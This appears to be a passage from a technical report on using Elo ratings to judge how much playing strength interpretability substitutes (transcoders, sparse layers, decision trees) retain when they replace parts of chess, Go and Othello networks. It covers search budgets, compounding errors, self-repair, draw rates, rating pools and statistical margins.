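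Search can repair some errors in the policy. In the first section's example, an untried move with a policy of 1% had a bonus of 0.20 once the position had 100 visits. Suppose the search tries the move only when its bonus reaches 0.20. If a substitute lowers the policy to 0.1%, the bonus takes 10,000 visits to reach that level, because it grows with the square root of the visits. A search of 1,000 visits would therefore find the move with the original policy but miss it with the substitute.

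A search averages the values of many positions, which tends to cancel value errors that vary randomly between positions but not a bias the positions share, such as a tendency to overrate attacks on the king. A later section follows such biases through a game.

How much Elo a given defect removes when the network plays with search has to be measured, and the nearest evidence comes from comparisons between whole networks. Monroe and colleagues' transformer was 278 Elo points stronger than the older convolutional network in policy play and 298 points stronger in value play. With search, its lead was 112 points at the shortest time limit and 105 with four times as long. Search therefore seems to have removed more than half of the gap, while extra thinking time made little difference. The two sets of figures come from different tournaments with different openings, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

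In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rated several networks of KataGo, a leading open-source program, at many search budgets. Each network's Elo rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of visits, and the lines for different networks were parallel. This agrees with the steady gap between the two Leela networks once search was running. It is unknown whether a network and a copy of it with a component replaced would also give parallel lines, because the replacement can introduce errors that no normally trained network makes.

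Search raises the retained share even if the loss in points stays constant. KataGo's latest network had an estimated rating of 2738 without search and 4500 with 512 playouts, or rounds of search, per move. Suppose a substitute lowers the rating by 500 points in both cases and the floor is a player rated 1000. The retained share is 1238/1738, or 71%, without search and 3000/3500, or 86%, with it, because search widens the gap between the floor and the original network. If the floor is a network, it should therefore get the same search as the others, and shares from different search budgets shouldn't be compared directly.

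Playing strength also depends on the search rule, as *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) found by running one set of networks under several rules in chess and 9-by-9 Go. The paper also notes that the best settings depend on the search budget. A constant c that suits the intact network may not suit one with a less reliable policy, which might do better with more exploration. A researcher could retune c and report a second rating, but the main rating should come from the unchanged settings because the retuned search would compensate for the substitute's faults.

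### Equal evaluations or equal time

Giving both sides equal time, as engine matches usually do, is right for choosing an engine but wrong for grading an explanation, because a readable substitute may be slow. Lin and colleagues' transcoders have 16,384 features per layer, and the program must compute all of them on each square to find the 30 strongest. That takes more than five times as much arithmetic as a 1,536-neuron MLP of the kind in Monroe and colleagues' network, which uses vectors of the same length.

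*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) varied only the number of search visits for a fixed chess network and found a gain of about 81 Elo per doubling. At that rate, a substitute that made the whole network four times slower would lose around 160 Elo at equal time, even if its outputs were perfect. A very fast substitute, such as a shallow decision tree, could allow more visits, which would offset some of the Elo lost to its errors. Giving each side the same number of network evaluations per move removes both effects.

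### Why separate losses don't add up

If 15 substitutes each lower the Elo by 20 points when tested one at a time, all 15 together could lower it by far more than 300 points, or by somewhat less. With several autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was far higher than the sum of the individual effects.

It could be higher because errors pass from layer to layer. Each substitute is trained on the inputs that its component receives in the intact network. When earlier layers also have substitutes, its inputs contain their errors, and it may respond badly to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in an 18-layer language model. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. When their largest set replaced all the MLPs but not the attention layers, the model's top prediction matched the intact model's on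 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the intact model got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

A simple model shows why the layers' response to errors matters so much. Let e be the size of the accumulated error, as a percentage of the normal activations. Each layer multiplies the existing error by a factor g, and its substitute adds a new error d:

e_next = g × e + d

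In the worst case, where errors never cancel, L layers produce a total error of d × (g^L − 1)/(g − 1), or d × L if g is exactly 1. With 15 layers and a new error of d = 2% per layer, the total is 16% for g = 0.9, 30% for g = 1 and 64% for g = 1.1. Tests of separate layers measure only d. In such tests on Leela, Lin and colleagues report that the average size of the error was under 0.3 of the average size of the true output in every layer, and explained variance was above 0.6. These figures don't bound the error when all the substitutes run together, because that error also depends on g.

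One remedy is to fit the substitutes in order, training each on the inputs it will receive from the earlier ones. This should raise the rating, but a later substitute may learn to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, a drawback shared with retraining a model around an autoencoder. Researchers therefore also need the rating from before this adjustment.

Testing one component at a time can also mislead because later parts of a network may compensate for a missing one, an effect called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it by running 1,209 factual prompts through a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on another prompt. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the expected token's score. Part of this recovery came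 from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score but now lowered it less.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism behind self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked at the final MLP after removing a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention module. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change, which suggested several mechanisms. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single mechanism, in which the compensating neurons are *counterweights* that always oppose the signal. Under this account, removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like a repair.

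To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps instead of deleting it. If a neuron switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. In four language models, 68 of the 81 neurons and similar units they tested instead changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. This is good evidence that these units don't switch on only in an emergency, but it doesn't settle the general question, because the only task was judging statements true or false, and all the units had weights that already pointed to words for truth or falsehood.

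If compensation is proportional, it affects imperfect substitutes as well as ablations. For example, a component might contribute a signal of 1 to the right move while a counterweight responds with −0.7, for a total of 0.3. If a substitute delivers only 0.8 of the signal, the counterweight's response shrinks to −0.56 and the total is 0.24, so a shortfall of 0.2 in the signal lowers the total by only 0.06. If the counterweight is also replaced, with a crude substitute that always returns −0.7, the total falls to 0.1, which is the full loss of 0.2. Testing either substitute alone would have missed most of that loss.

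Self-repair also raises the ablated floor, because it makes the ablated network stronger, and this narrows the range between the floor and the intact network. If an important component has so much backup that ablating it lowers the rating by only 60 points, a substitute that lowers it by 30 has a retained share of 50%, and a small error in any of the ratings changes that share a lot. Ahmad and colleagues also found that ablating with zeros, averages or outputs from other prompts removes different amounts of the signal, depending on the data, so the floor depends on the kind of ablation.

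All of this work on self-repair comes from language models. The nearest finding for Leela is that several layers do similar jobs. In a position where White could checkmate on h7, Lin and colleagues found three attention features, each in a different layer, that carried information about a bishop's control of that square. Cutting the connection between the bishop and h7 in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the signal instead of removing it, so the drop doesn't measure what the network would lose if every copy were missing.

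Removing two components separately can lower Elo by a different total than removing them together. Suppose the network can use either of two features to detect a back-rank mate. Removing either one alone does not lower Elo, but removing both lowers it by 200 points. If one feature instead supplies the input that the other needs, removing either one lowers Elo by 200 points, and so does removing both. The separate losses add up to 0 in the first case and 400 in the second.

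A useful experiment reports the rating with every component replaced and at a few intermediate stages. The Othello experiments, for instance, replaced the neurons that the trees described well in the first few layers or the last few, and varied the number of layers. The Elo lost with each additional replacement depends on the order in which the components are replaced. Averaging over many orders would divide the total loss more fairly among the components, but it would require many more matches.

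### Retained Elo beside loss recovered

For a game-playing network, loss recovered would normally be calculated from the prediction loss of the policy or the value, and loss recovered differs from retained Elo in more than its units.

| | Loss recovered | Retained Elo |
|---|---|---|
| What is averaged | Prediction loss in each position | Results of whole games |
| Positions | A fixed set, usually from other players' games | Those the altered network reaches in play, plus those in its search |
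| Baseline | The ablated network | None for the rating itself, a stated floor for the share |
| Cost | Three passes over the set | Hundreds or thousands of games |

A gap that looks small in loss recovered can be large in Elo. Monroe and colleagues trained some small networks, with about 4 million parameters each, that differed in how they represented the geometry of the board. The best had a policy loss of 0.330 and the worst 0.363, and in searchless play they were 83 Elo apart. Suppose the worst network were a substitute for the best, and an ablated network had a loss of 2. Loss recovered would be (2 − 0.363)/(2 − 0.330), or 98%, but the worst network's expected score against the best is only 0.38.

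Other tests on fixed positions can miss a gap in playing strength in the same way. Monroe and colleagues' large transformer solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles in policy play, and the older convolutional network solved 92.5% in value play, but their ratings were 206 points apart.

The computation a match requires depends mostly on the search. At the shortest of Monroe and colleagues' time limits, the convolutional network performed about 160,000 playouts per game, or 320 million for one player over 2,000 games. Three passes over their test set of 1.4 million positions take 4.2 million evaluations. Without search, a policy player that makes 60 moves a game needs only 120,000 evaluations for 2,000 games, fewer than the three passes require. A researcher could therefore use matches without search to weed out poor substitutes, and run matches with search only for the few that remain.

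## How far an Elo difference can be trusted

Matches can screen substitutes only if the results separate good substitutes from poor ones. A match is a sample of games, so the Elo difference calculated from it has a margin of error, which depends mostly on the number of games and how many are draws.

### How many games a match needs

Suppose two players are equally strong and draw a fraction d of their games. A draw scores exactly the expected half point, and every other game misses it by half a point, so the variance of one result is (1 − d)/4. Over n independent games, the average score has

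standard error = √((1 − d)/(4n))

If a player scores a fraction S of the available points, the Elo difference is 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)). The slope of this formula is 174/(S × (1 − S)), or 695 at S = 0.5, so one percentage point of score corresponds to about 7 Elo when the players are nearly equal. With 30% draws and 1,000 games, the standard error of the score is 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 18 Elo.

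| Games, with 30% draws | 95% margin in Elo |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±57 |
| 400 | ±28 |
| 1,000 | ±18 |
| 4,000 | ±9 |
| 13,000 | ±5 |

Even prominent matches can be too short to measure an Elo difference well. In the 100-game final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). That score implies a lead of 53 Elo, with a margin of ±51 if the games were independent. Leela lost one game on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug, and that half point changed the implied lead by 3 to 4 Elo.

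The margin is wider in one-sided matches because Elo changes faster with score. At a score of 95%, one percentage point corresponds to 37 Elo. If 8% of the games in such a match are draws, 1,000 games give a margin of ±38 Elo.

The errors matter even more when the result is a share. In the earlier example, ablating a component lowers the rating by 60 points and replacing it with a substitute lowers it by 30. If a 1,000-game match measured each drop to ±18 points, the retained share would be 50%, give or take about 34 percentage points.

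Picking the best of many candidates is even harder. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, simulated a contest among ten chess openings whose true win rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points. With 290 games each, the opening with the best results was truly the best in only 44% of simulations. Raising that share to 80% took about 5,000 games each. The same arithmetic applies to ten substitutes whose true win rates are equally close.

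Flick and colleagues also report a real result that shrank on retesting. In their first set of games, between weakened copies of Stockfish, the opening move d3 won 40.0% of the time and the other nine moves won 46.9%. In new games the figures were 37.4% and 40.0%, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. Luck usually explains part of a candidate's place at the top or bottom of a list, so a researcher who picks a substitute from a screening round should measure its Elo in new games.

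Rating errors also distort predictions. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that a scale suitable for estimating ratings needs a correction before it can be used to predict results from noisy ratings. For example, suppose a measured lead of 200 points is equally likely to be a true lead of 0 or 400. The expected score is then the average of 0.50 and 0.91, or 0.70, but the Elo formula gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead.

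### Varied openings, each played twice

These margins assume that every game adds new information. Repeating the same two games, one with each colour, a thousand times would make the calculated margin tiny but add no evidence beyond the first pair. To avoid repeats on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added slight randomness to their searchless player's first five moves, using a temperature of 0.005, and had it play its top move after that.

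Many openings favour one side, which adds luck to the results. Testers therefore play each opening twice, swapping colours so that each program gets the better side once. A program can score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points across the pair. *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, which describes Stockfish's testing system, calculates the error from the spread of these five outcomes. It reports that this saves a substantial amount of testing compared with treating each game separately.

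In a match published by NextChessMove, a site that tests chess engines, one engine won 8,183 games, lost 2,260 and drew 9,557, which puts it 106 Elo ahead. Treating the 20,000 games as independent gives a margin of ±3.5 Elo. The correct margin is ±2.1, because an opening that helps an engine in one game of a pair hurts it in the other, so the pair totals vary much less than they would if the games were independent. Without the pairing, the same precision would have taken about 2.7 times as many games.

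Small differences still take long matches to measure. In Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Stockfish played 50,000 paired games against a copy that could look up exact results for endgames with few pieces. The version without the tables finished 1.3 ± 1.5 Elo behind, so the match didn't settle whether the tables helped at all. Similarly, a match can put a limit on how much strength a substitute loses, but it can't show that the loss is zero.

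### Ratings from different pools

More games make a rating more precise within its pool of opponents, but they don't make it valid in another pool. The largest searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues had a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. The difference is 596 points, and a player who really led an opponent by that much would be expected to score 97% against them.

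Ruoss and colleagues set this network's tournament rating to 2299, its rating against bots, and rated every other program relative to it, so the tournament rating is not a third measurement.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap but didn't test which matters most. First, people tend to resign hopeless positions while bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a won game because it scored several moves as equally winning. Second, few people on Lichess play against bots, so few games connect the two rating scales. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots may punish more severely than people do. Only the second explanation is purely about the scales, since the other two describe weaknesses that some opponents exploit and others don't.

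The Elo difference between two programs may depend on the pool in which they are rated. Ruoss and colleagues rated several of their programs in both an engine tournament and the Lichess bot pool, and comparing the two sets of ratings suggests that they don't differ by a single constant.

| Program | Engine tournament | Lichess bots |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 |
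| Leela, highest policy | 2292 | 2224 |
| Searchless network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 |
| Searchless network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 2713 |

Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy in the tournament but only 396 against the bots. The share of Elo that an explanation retains, measured across that range, would therefore depend on the pool of opponents, even with the same programs at both ends.

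Ratings can also change between versions of the same study. Monroe and Chalmers quote a rating of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy from an earlier version of the study by Ruoss and colleagues, but the later version gives 1777. Both give 2299 for the largest searchless network. The puzzle scores changed too, so the versions probably differ in more than the field of opponents. Copying a floor's rating from an older paper could therefore introduce an error larger than many of the effects a substitution experiment is meant to detect.

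This problem affects the "best human" floor most. The usual way to connect two pools is through a player who competes in both. The network of Ruoss and colleagues did, and its two ratings differed by almost 600 points. In the earlier illustration, the intact network was rated 3600, the altered one 3100 and the best human 2850, so the retained share was 33%. If the human's rating on the engine scale were 596 points lower, at 2254, the share would be 63%. This correction may not apply to a human champion, who doesn't have that network's particular weaknesses. But nobody knows the right correction, and the uncertainty covers most of the range between a poor explanation and a fairly good one.

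*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (FIDE, 2025) reports that results between human players did not follow the official table of expected scores published by FIDE, the international chess federation, and that FIDE compressed its rating scale in March 2024 to correct this. For engines, the independent tester Pohl abandons the human scale in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (2026), fixing one version of Stockfish at 3854 and calling the unit "Celo", for computer Elo.

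A safer floor is a specific program that anyone can run in the same tournament as the altered network. Researchers can then separately estimate how that program compares with the best humans, with a much wider margin of error.

### Draws between very strong players

Strong chess programs draw most of their games from ordinary openings, and this shrinks the Elo difference between them. If a fraction d of the games are draws and the stronger side wins a fraction w of the rest, its score is

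S = d/2 + (1 − d) × w

Suppose one network wins three quarters of its decisive games against another. If 30% of all their games are draws, it scores 67.5%, a lead of 127 Elo. If 90% are draws, it scores 52.5%, a lead of 17 Elo. Even if it won every decisive game in that second case, its lead would be only 35 Elo.

Draw rates this high are normal. In a test by Pohl, Stockfish 16 played 1,000 games from balanced openings against Torch, another top engine. It won 64, lost 20 and drew 916, for a lead of 15 Elo. With a second set of balanced openings, the lead was 24 Elo and 91.1% of the games were draws.

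More thinking time can shrink the Elo difference further. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish at three time limits with a balanced set of openings. Version 18 leads version 8, which is nine years older, by 521 points at the fastest limit and by about 350 at the two slower ones. A likely reason is that more games end in draws with more time, though the older version may also benefit more from the extra time.

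Draws also shrink the margin of error, but by less than they shrink the lead in score. For a fixed w, the lead is proportional to 1 − d, while the standard error is proportional to √(1 − d). Going from 30% to 90% draws therefore cuts the lead by a factor of 7 and the error by a factor of about 2.6, so detecting the same advantage in decisive games takes about seven times as many games in total.

The usual remedy is to start from openings that give White a large advantage, close to the boundary between a draw and a win. Each engine then has to win with White and hold the draw with Black. Pohl's *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* predicts that draws in Stockfish's own tests will fall from around 90% to around 50%. Pohl's rating list from January 2026 is consistent with this. Over 120,000 games from such openings, White won 49.7%, Black won 0.8% and 49.5% were draws. In *COMPLETED*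 (Modern Times), a forum member reports about 93% draws in an engine tournament with ordinary openings and 58% in a rerun with unbalanced ones.

Long games produce many draws, even from unbalanced openings. In *VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, updated November 2026), each engine had 30 minutes per game plus five seconds per move. Of 27,000 games from such openings, 63.4% were drawn and Black won only 39 games.

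An opening book can also be too unbalanced to reveal a difference in strength. The discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* describes a 1,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which searched twice as many positions per move. For about a quarter of the openings, White won whichever copy was playing it, so each copy won one game of the pair.

Some testers object that unbalanced openings measure a different skill. In the forum thread *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?*, started by Matovic, one participant argues that unbalanced openings give a much weaker engine wins it could never earn from equal positions. Another proposes keeping equal positions but having the top engines play weaker opponents, which also reduces draws. A Stockfish maintainer quoted in the thread was largely happy with unbalanced openings but had found a case where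 the measured Elo differed considerably between the two kinds. Such a difference would be informative about a substitute, because a program may evaluate quiet positions well and fail in sharp ones, and a researcher who uses only one kind of opening would not find out.

Counting pairs instead of games gives a larger Elo difference for the same play. Pohl's January list puts the newest Stockfish 22 points ahead of version 17.1 when counting games and 68 points ahead when counting each pair as one win, draw or loss. The Stockfish 19 release announcement in September 2026 described the improvement over version 18 both as a gain of up to 44 Elo and as more than three pairs won for every pair lost.

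Larger numbers aren't necessarily better evidence. In the NextChessMove match, the lead was 106 ± 2.1 by games and 232 ± 5.7 by pairs. The first is 50 times its margin and the second 41 times, so counting pairs as single results lost some information here. Stockfish's testing system instead uses *normalized Elo*, which divides the lead in score by the standard deviation σ of a single game, estimated from the pair totals:

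normalized Elo = 347 × (S − 0.5)/σ

The margin of error for normalized Elo depends only on the number of games, not the draw rate, and is about ±22 for 1,000 games. This makes normalized Elo suitable for deciding how long a test should run. But it does not predict scores, so measuring retained Elo also requires the ordinary rating.

Draw compression makes a substitute in a strong chess network with search look better than it is, because many games are drawn and even a clear deficit in the decisive ones lowers its Elo only slightly. Go mostly avoids this problem because the usual scoring gives one side an extra half point, which rules out draws.

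### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single rating per player implies that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock, paper and scissors break this rule. All three get the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even score for matches that one side always wins.

Real programs can form such cycles too. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs and looked closely at three: a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo with its value network, another with its policy network, and an older program, Zen.

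| Match | Actual score of the first player | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The two AlphaGo versions differ in which parts of the program they use, and a substitution experiment creates the same kind of difference.

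The choice of opponents can even reverse the ranking. With only these three programs in the pool, fitting Elo to the actual scores places the policy version about 170 points above Zen. If the pool contained ten copies of the value version, which beats the policy version but loses to Zen, the policy version would fall to about 120 points below Zen, even though it beats Zen in every game. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies can inflate ratings in this way. The risk is particularly relevant to a tournament among many altered versions of one network, because most of the players are nearly identical. Their alternative, *Nash averaging*, weights opponents by a game-theoretic equilibrium, so that adding copies doesn't change the result.

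Elo also assumes that rating differences add up, which is a stronger condition than transitivity. If A is 100 points above B and B is 150 above C, then A has to be 250 above C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that when differences don't add up, Elo can misrank players even if they form no cycle. For example, suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. A has a winning score against both, but Elo rates B about 77 points above A because B scores so heavily against C.

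Their remedy gives each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v, and predicts results from v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B). A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In this example, B has high consistency and A has low consistency, so A can have the highest strength without having to beat C reliably.

Flick and colleagues found a similar failure among three strength settings of one engine. The top setting scored 93.8% against the middle one, a lead of 470 Elo. The middle setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest, so the top setting should have been far more than 470 points above the lowest, but its measured lead was 474. The 18 games it lost to the lowest setting were long and all ended in checkmate. Flick and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but they suggest that it was the random errors the engine makes at limited strength,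 which have more chances to matter in a long game. A substitute that fails only occasionally could produce the same pattern.

How common such failures are depends on the players. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players, and the pairs who had played each other often enough to give a reliable score fitted a fully transitive pattern. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) criticises an earlier claim that cycles make Elo "fail", because the claim came without a proof or a precise definition of failure. One number is usually a good summary for ordinary chess players. Altered networks are less ordinary, because a substitute can leave most of a player's skill intact but add one specific weakness. Opponents who happen to reach that weakness will beat the network far more often than its rating predicts.

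### What to report with the rating

The most useful addition to an Elo rating is the direct result against the intact network, with wins, draws and losses listed separately. This result doesn't depend on who else was in the tournament, and it makes draw compression visible. In a fine-tuning study covered in a later section, one model's rating on a ladder of opponents conflicts with its head-to-head result, which the rating alone would have hidden.

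The report should also name the opponents and give the number of games, the margin of error and the set of openings. For searchless play, it has to include the temperature, which made a difference of 900 points for Leela. For play with search, it should give the budget in evaluations or positions, because a time limit allows different amounts of search on different machines. When Flick and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same limit of 10 milliseconds per move, draws at the lowest setting rose from 1.1% to 18.8%. They had changed both the computer and the program that ran the games, so they couldn't tell which caused the increase.

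Rules outside the network also affect the measured Elo. In the repeat experiment, 35 of the 113 draws at the lowest setting were games that reached a limit of 300 half-moves. On Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves once all of them looked more than 99% winning, so that the player would finish its games. Such help could hide the kind of damage a substitute causes, so a test of retained Elo should leave it out or report the rating without it.

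Matches against a third program can test whether a single Elo difference adequately describes the altered network's loss of strength. Suppose the intact network is 150 Elo above the third program and the altered network is 100 below the intact one. The altered network should then be 50 Elo above the third program and score about 57% against it. If it scores 40% over 1,000 games, the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the games it lost may show what the substitute gets wrong.

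## What substitution experiments on game networks have found

The closest published experiments each carry out only part of a retained-Elo measurement. Some researchers have replaced parts of a game-playing network with something readable, or only built the replacements, but played no games with them. Others have played rated games with an altered program, but did not base the alteration on an explanation.

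| Network | Replacement | Built from an explanation? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OthelloGPT | Decision trees for selected neurons | Yes | Accuracy at predicting legal moves |
| Leela (BT4) | Sparse layers for every MLP and attention module | Partly, since some features have tested labels | Reconstruction error of each layer |
| Maia-3 | A transcoder for two MLPs | Partly | Reconstruction error |
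| Leela (T82) | Nothing in place of the removed layers | No | Elo |
| Stockfish | A hand-written evaluation instead of a network | No, people wrote it before the network existed | Elo |

### Decision trees in OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT is a 25-million-parameter transformer trained on sequences of random legal Othello moves. It learned to give every legal move about the same probability, and it predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

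*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted its trees to the model's MLP neurons using 320 yes-or-no facts about the game. These describe what is on each of the 64 squares (the player's own disc, the opponent's or none), which square was played last, and which discs that move flipped. A tree four questions deep has at most 16 end points, each predicting one activation value for the neuron. Even so, the trees in layer 5 accounted for more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

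The researchers then replaced the well-described neurons with the trees in the first few layers or the last few, excluding the final layer, and legal-move accuracy stayed high. When they instead deleted the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. Without this comparison, the high accuracy with the trees could have meant that the neurons didn't matter.

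This is the clearest case of a game network running on explicit rules, but it was easier than a full substitution because the trees replaced only neurons they already described well. In layer 5, the other 1,135 neurons (55%) kept their original weights and may have made up for some of the trees' errors.

The trees also take the true board as input, whereas the original neurons rely on a record of the board that earlier layers compute from the list of moves. A tree in layer 5 gets correct inputs even if substitutes in earlier layers have damaged that record, so its output can't pass on their errors. Trees that took the board from the model's activations predicted the neurons about as well, but the researchers did the replacement with trees that used the true board.

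Legal-move accuracy can also be high when the model scores legal moves only slightly above illegal ones. If a position has K legal moves, a prediction counts as correct when the model's top K squares are all legal. In one example, deleting neurons left a legal move with a raw score of 2.60, while illegal squares had scores of about 2.26. The legal move was only 1.4 times as probable as an illegal one, but the prediction still counted as correct.

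In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. In a more targeted test, the researchers deleted, for each square, the neurons whose trees described one such pattern. The probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 1.5% of those where a different pattern did. For squares outside the central 16, the figures were 7.7% and 0.8%. The trees therefore identify relevant neurons, but other parts of the model usually keep the move probable without them.

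OthelloGPT has no playing strength for an explanation to retain. Its training on random moves didn't favor good moves over bad ones, so a player that followed its predictions would be about as strong as one that picks legal moves at random, which is the level a rating scale would normally use as its floor.

### Sparse layers for all of Leela

Lin and colleagues worked with a much stronger player, a Leela network called BT4, and covered far more of it. Their sparse replacement layers cover all 15 MLPs and all 15 attention modules, so together they could replace nearly all of the computation between the input and the output heads. However, Lin and colleagues report only how closely each replacement copies its own module. They report no results, on single positions or in games, from a network that runs on the replacements.

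They used the replacements to find features, then tested those features in the original network. To remove a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and ran Leela's original later layers on the result. Anything the sparse layers had failed to capture therefore stayed in place. This is a good way to test what a feature does, but it doesn't test whether the features alone are enough to play chess.

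The test worked well in the position with the checkmate on h7. Leela gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed White's g2 pawn, which is irrelevant to the mate, the mating move's probability rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn but removed the feature that detects it, the probability rose to 90.6%. The close match is strong evidence that this feature carries the information about the pawn that affects the move. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn made Leela overrate its defensive position, although this conclusion rests on a single example.

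The evidence for the replacement layers themselves is the two figures given earlier, an error ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. The error ratio is less impressive than it looks, because a large part of a module's output can be the same in every position. If a layer had an error ratio of exactly 0.3 and an explained variance of exactly 0.6, its squared error would be about 9% of the average squared output and 40% of the variance, so the variance would be about 22% of the average squared output. A substitute that always returned the average output would then have an error ratio of √0.22, or about 0.47.

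An average error also doesn't show which moves it affects. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for Leela's top-ranked move with the 100 most influential for its second-ranked move. Of all the features in the two sets combined, an average of only 7% appeared in both. A substitute could therefore reproduce almost everything in a layer but lose a few features that support the top-ranked move, which would put the second-ranked move first.

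Lin and colleagues gave the intact network 85,000 puzzles with forced checkmates, and it solved 99.6% of the mates in one and 70.7% of the mates in five. It also won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. The missing test is to give the network the same puzzles with all 30 replacement layers in place. This would be simple to run and would show whether the altered network can still calculate. A match without search would then measure the altered network's retained Elo. Replacing one layer at a time would also show where the errors start to build up.

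### A transcoder for Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained their transcoder on an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3, a different kind of chess network, which predicts the move that a human player of a given rating would make. The largest version of Maia-3 is right 57.1% of the time. The transcoder covers the MLPs in the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers. Monroe and colleagues chose these layers partly to save computation and partly because they had found the most readable features there in early tests.

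Monroe and colleagues' transcoder has a reconstruction error of 1.6% on activations scaled to a variance of about 1, so it explains roughly 98% of the variance. This is far above the minimum that Lin and colleagues report, but the two transcoders had different limits on how many features could be active. Lin and colleagues allowed 30 per square. Monroe and colleagues give a sparsity of 0.90. If this means that nine features in ten are off, hundreds of their 8,192 features are active at once. More active features make a layer easier to copy, but they also give a person more to read for every position.

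Monroe and colleagues labelled features for forks, pins and other patterns, but they didn't play games with the transcoder in place. A higher Elo wouldn't necessarily be a good result for Maia-3, because the network is meant to reproduce human mistakes. If a substitute failed to copy weak players' blunders, the altered network might win more games while being a worse copy of the original. The share of human moves the altered network predicts correctly would be a better measure.

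### Ratings for Leela without its last layers

The best data on how a damaged network's Elo changes come from Sandmann and colleagues, who removed layers from the end of T82, a Leela network with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. They set the removed layers' outputs to zero but kept the rescaling steps between them, and fed the result into the unchanged policy head. This produced 16 players, from one with no working layers to the intact network.

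The players met in a tournament with 400 games per pair, and each always played its top move. Stockfish ended a game once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 13 pawns. The shares and expected points below are calculated from the published ratings, using the network with no working layers as the floor.

| Layers running | Rating | Share of the range | Expected points in 1,000 games against the intact network |
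|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 351 | 0% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 993 | 33% | 0.6 |
| 11 | 1082 | 38% | 1.1 |
| 13 | 1356 | 52% | 5 |
| 14 | 1670 | 69% | 31 |
| 15 (intact) | 2268 | 100% | 500 |

Without its last layer, the network would score only about 3% against the intact version, but it retains 69% of the Elo range because the floor is so weak.

Playing strength rises quickly over the first six layers, hardly changes over the next five, and then climbs by 1,186 Elo points over the last four. The last four layers don't produce that gain alone, because they depend on the output of the earlier layers. Removing four early layers instead would be a different experiment and could easily reduce strength more.

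Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the tournament with moves drawn at random according to their probabilities, and entered the same players against other bots on Lichess. The retained share of the 14-layer network can therefore be calculated under five sets of conditions.

| Conditions | No layers | 14 layers | Intact | Points lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, top move | 351 | 1670 | 2268 | 598 | 69% |
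| Tournament, random draws | 46 | 1119 | 1367 | 248 | 81% |
| Lichess bullet | 817 | 1622 | 2306 | 684 | 54% |
| Lichess blitz | 545 | 1482 | 2099 | 617 | 60% |
| Lichess rapid | 492 | 1637 | 2237 | 600 | 66% |

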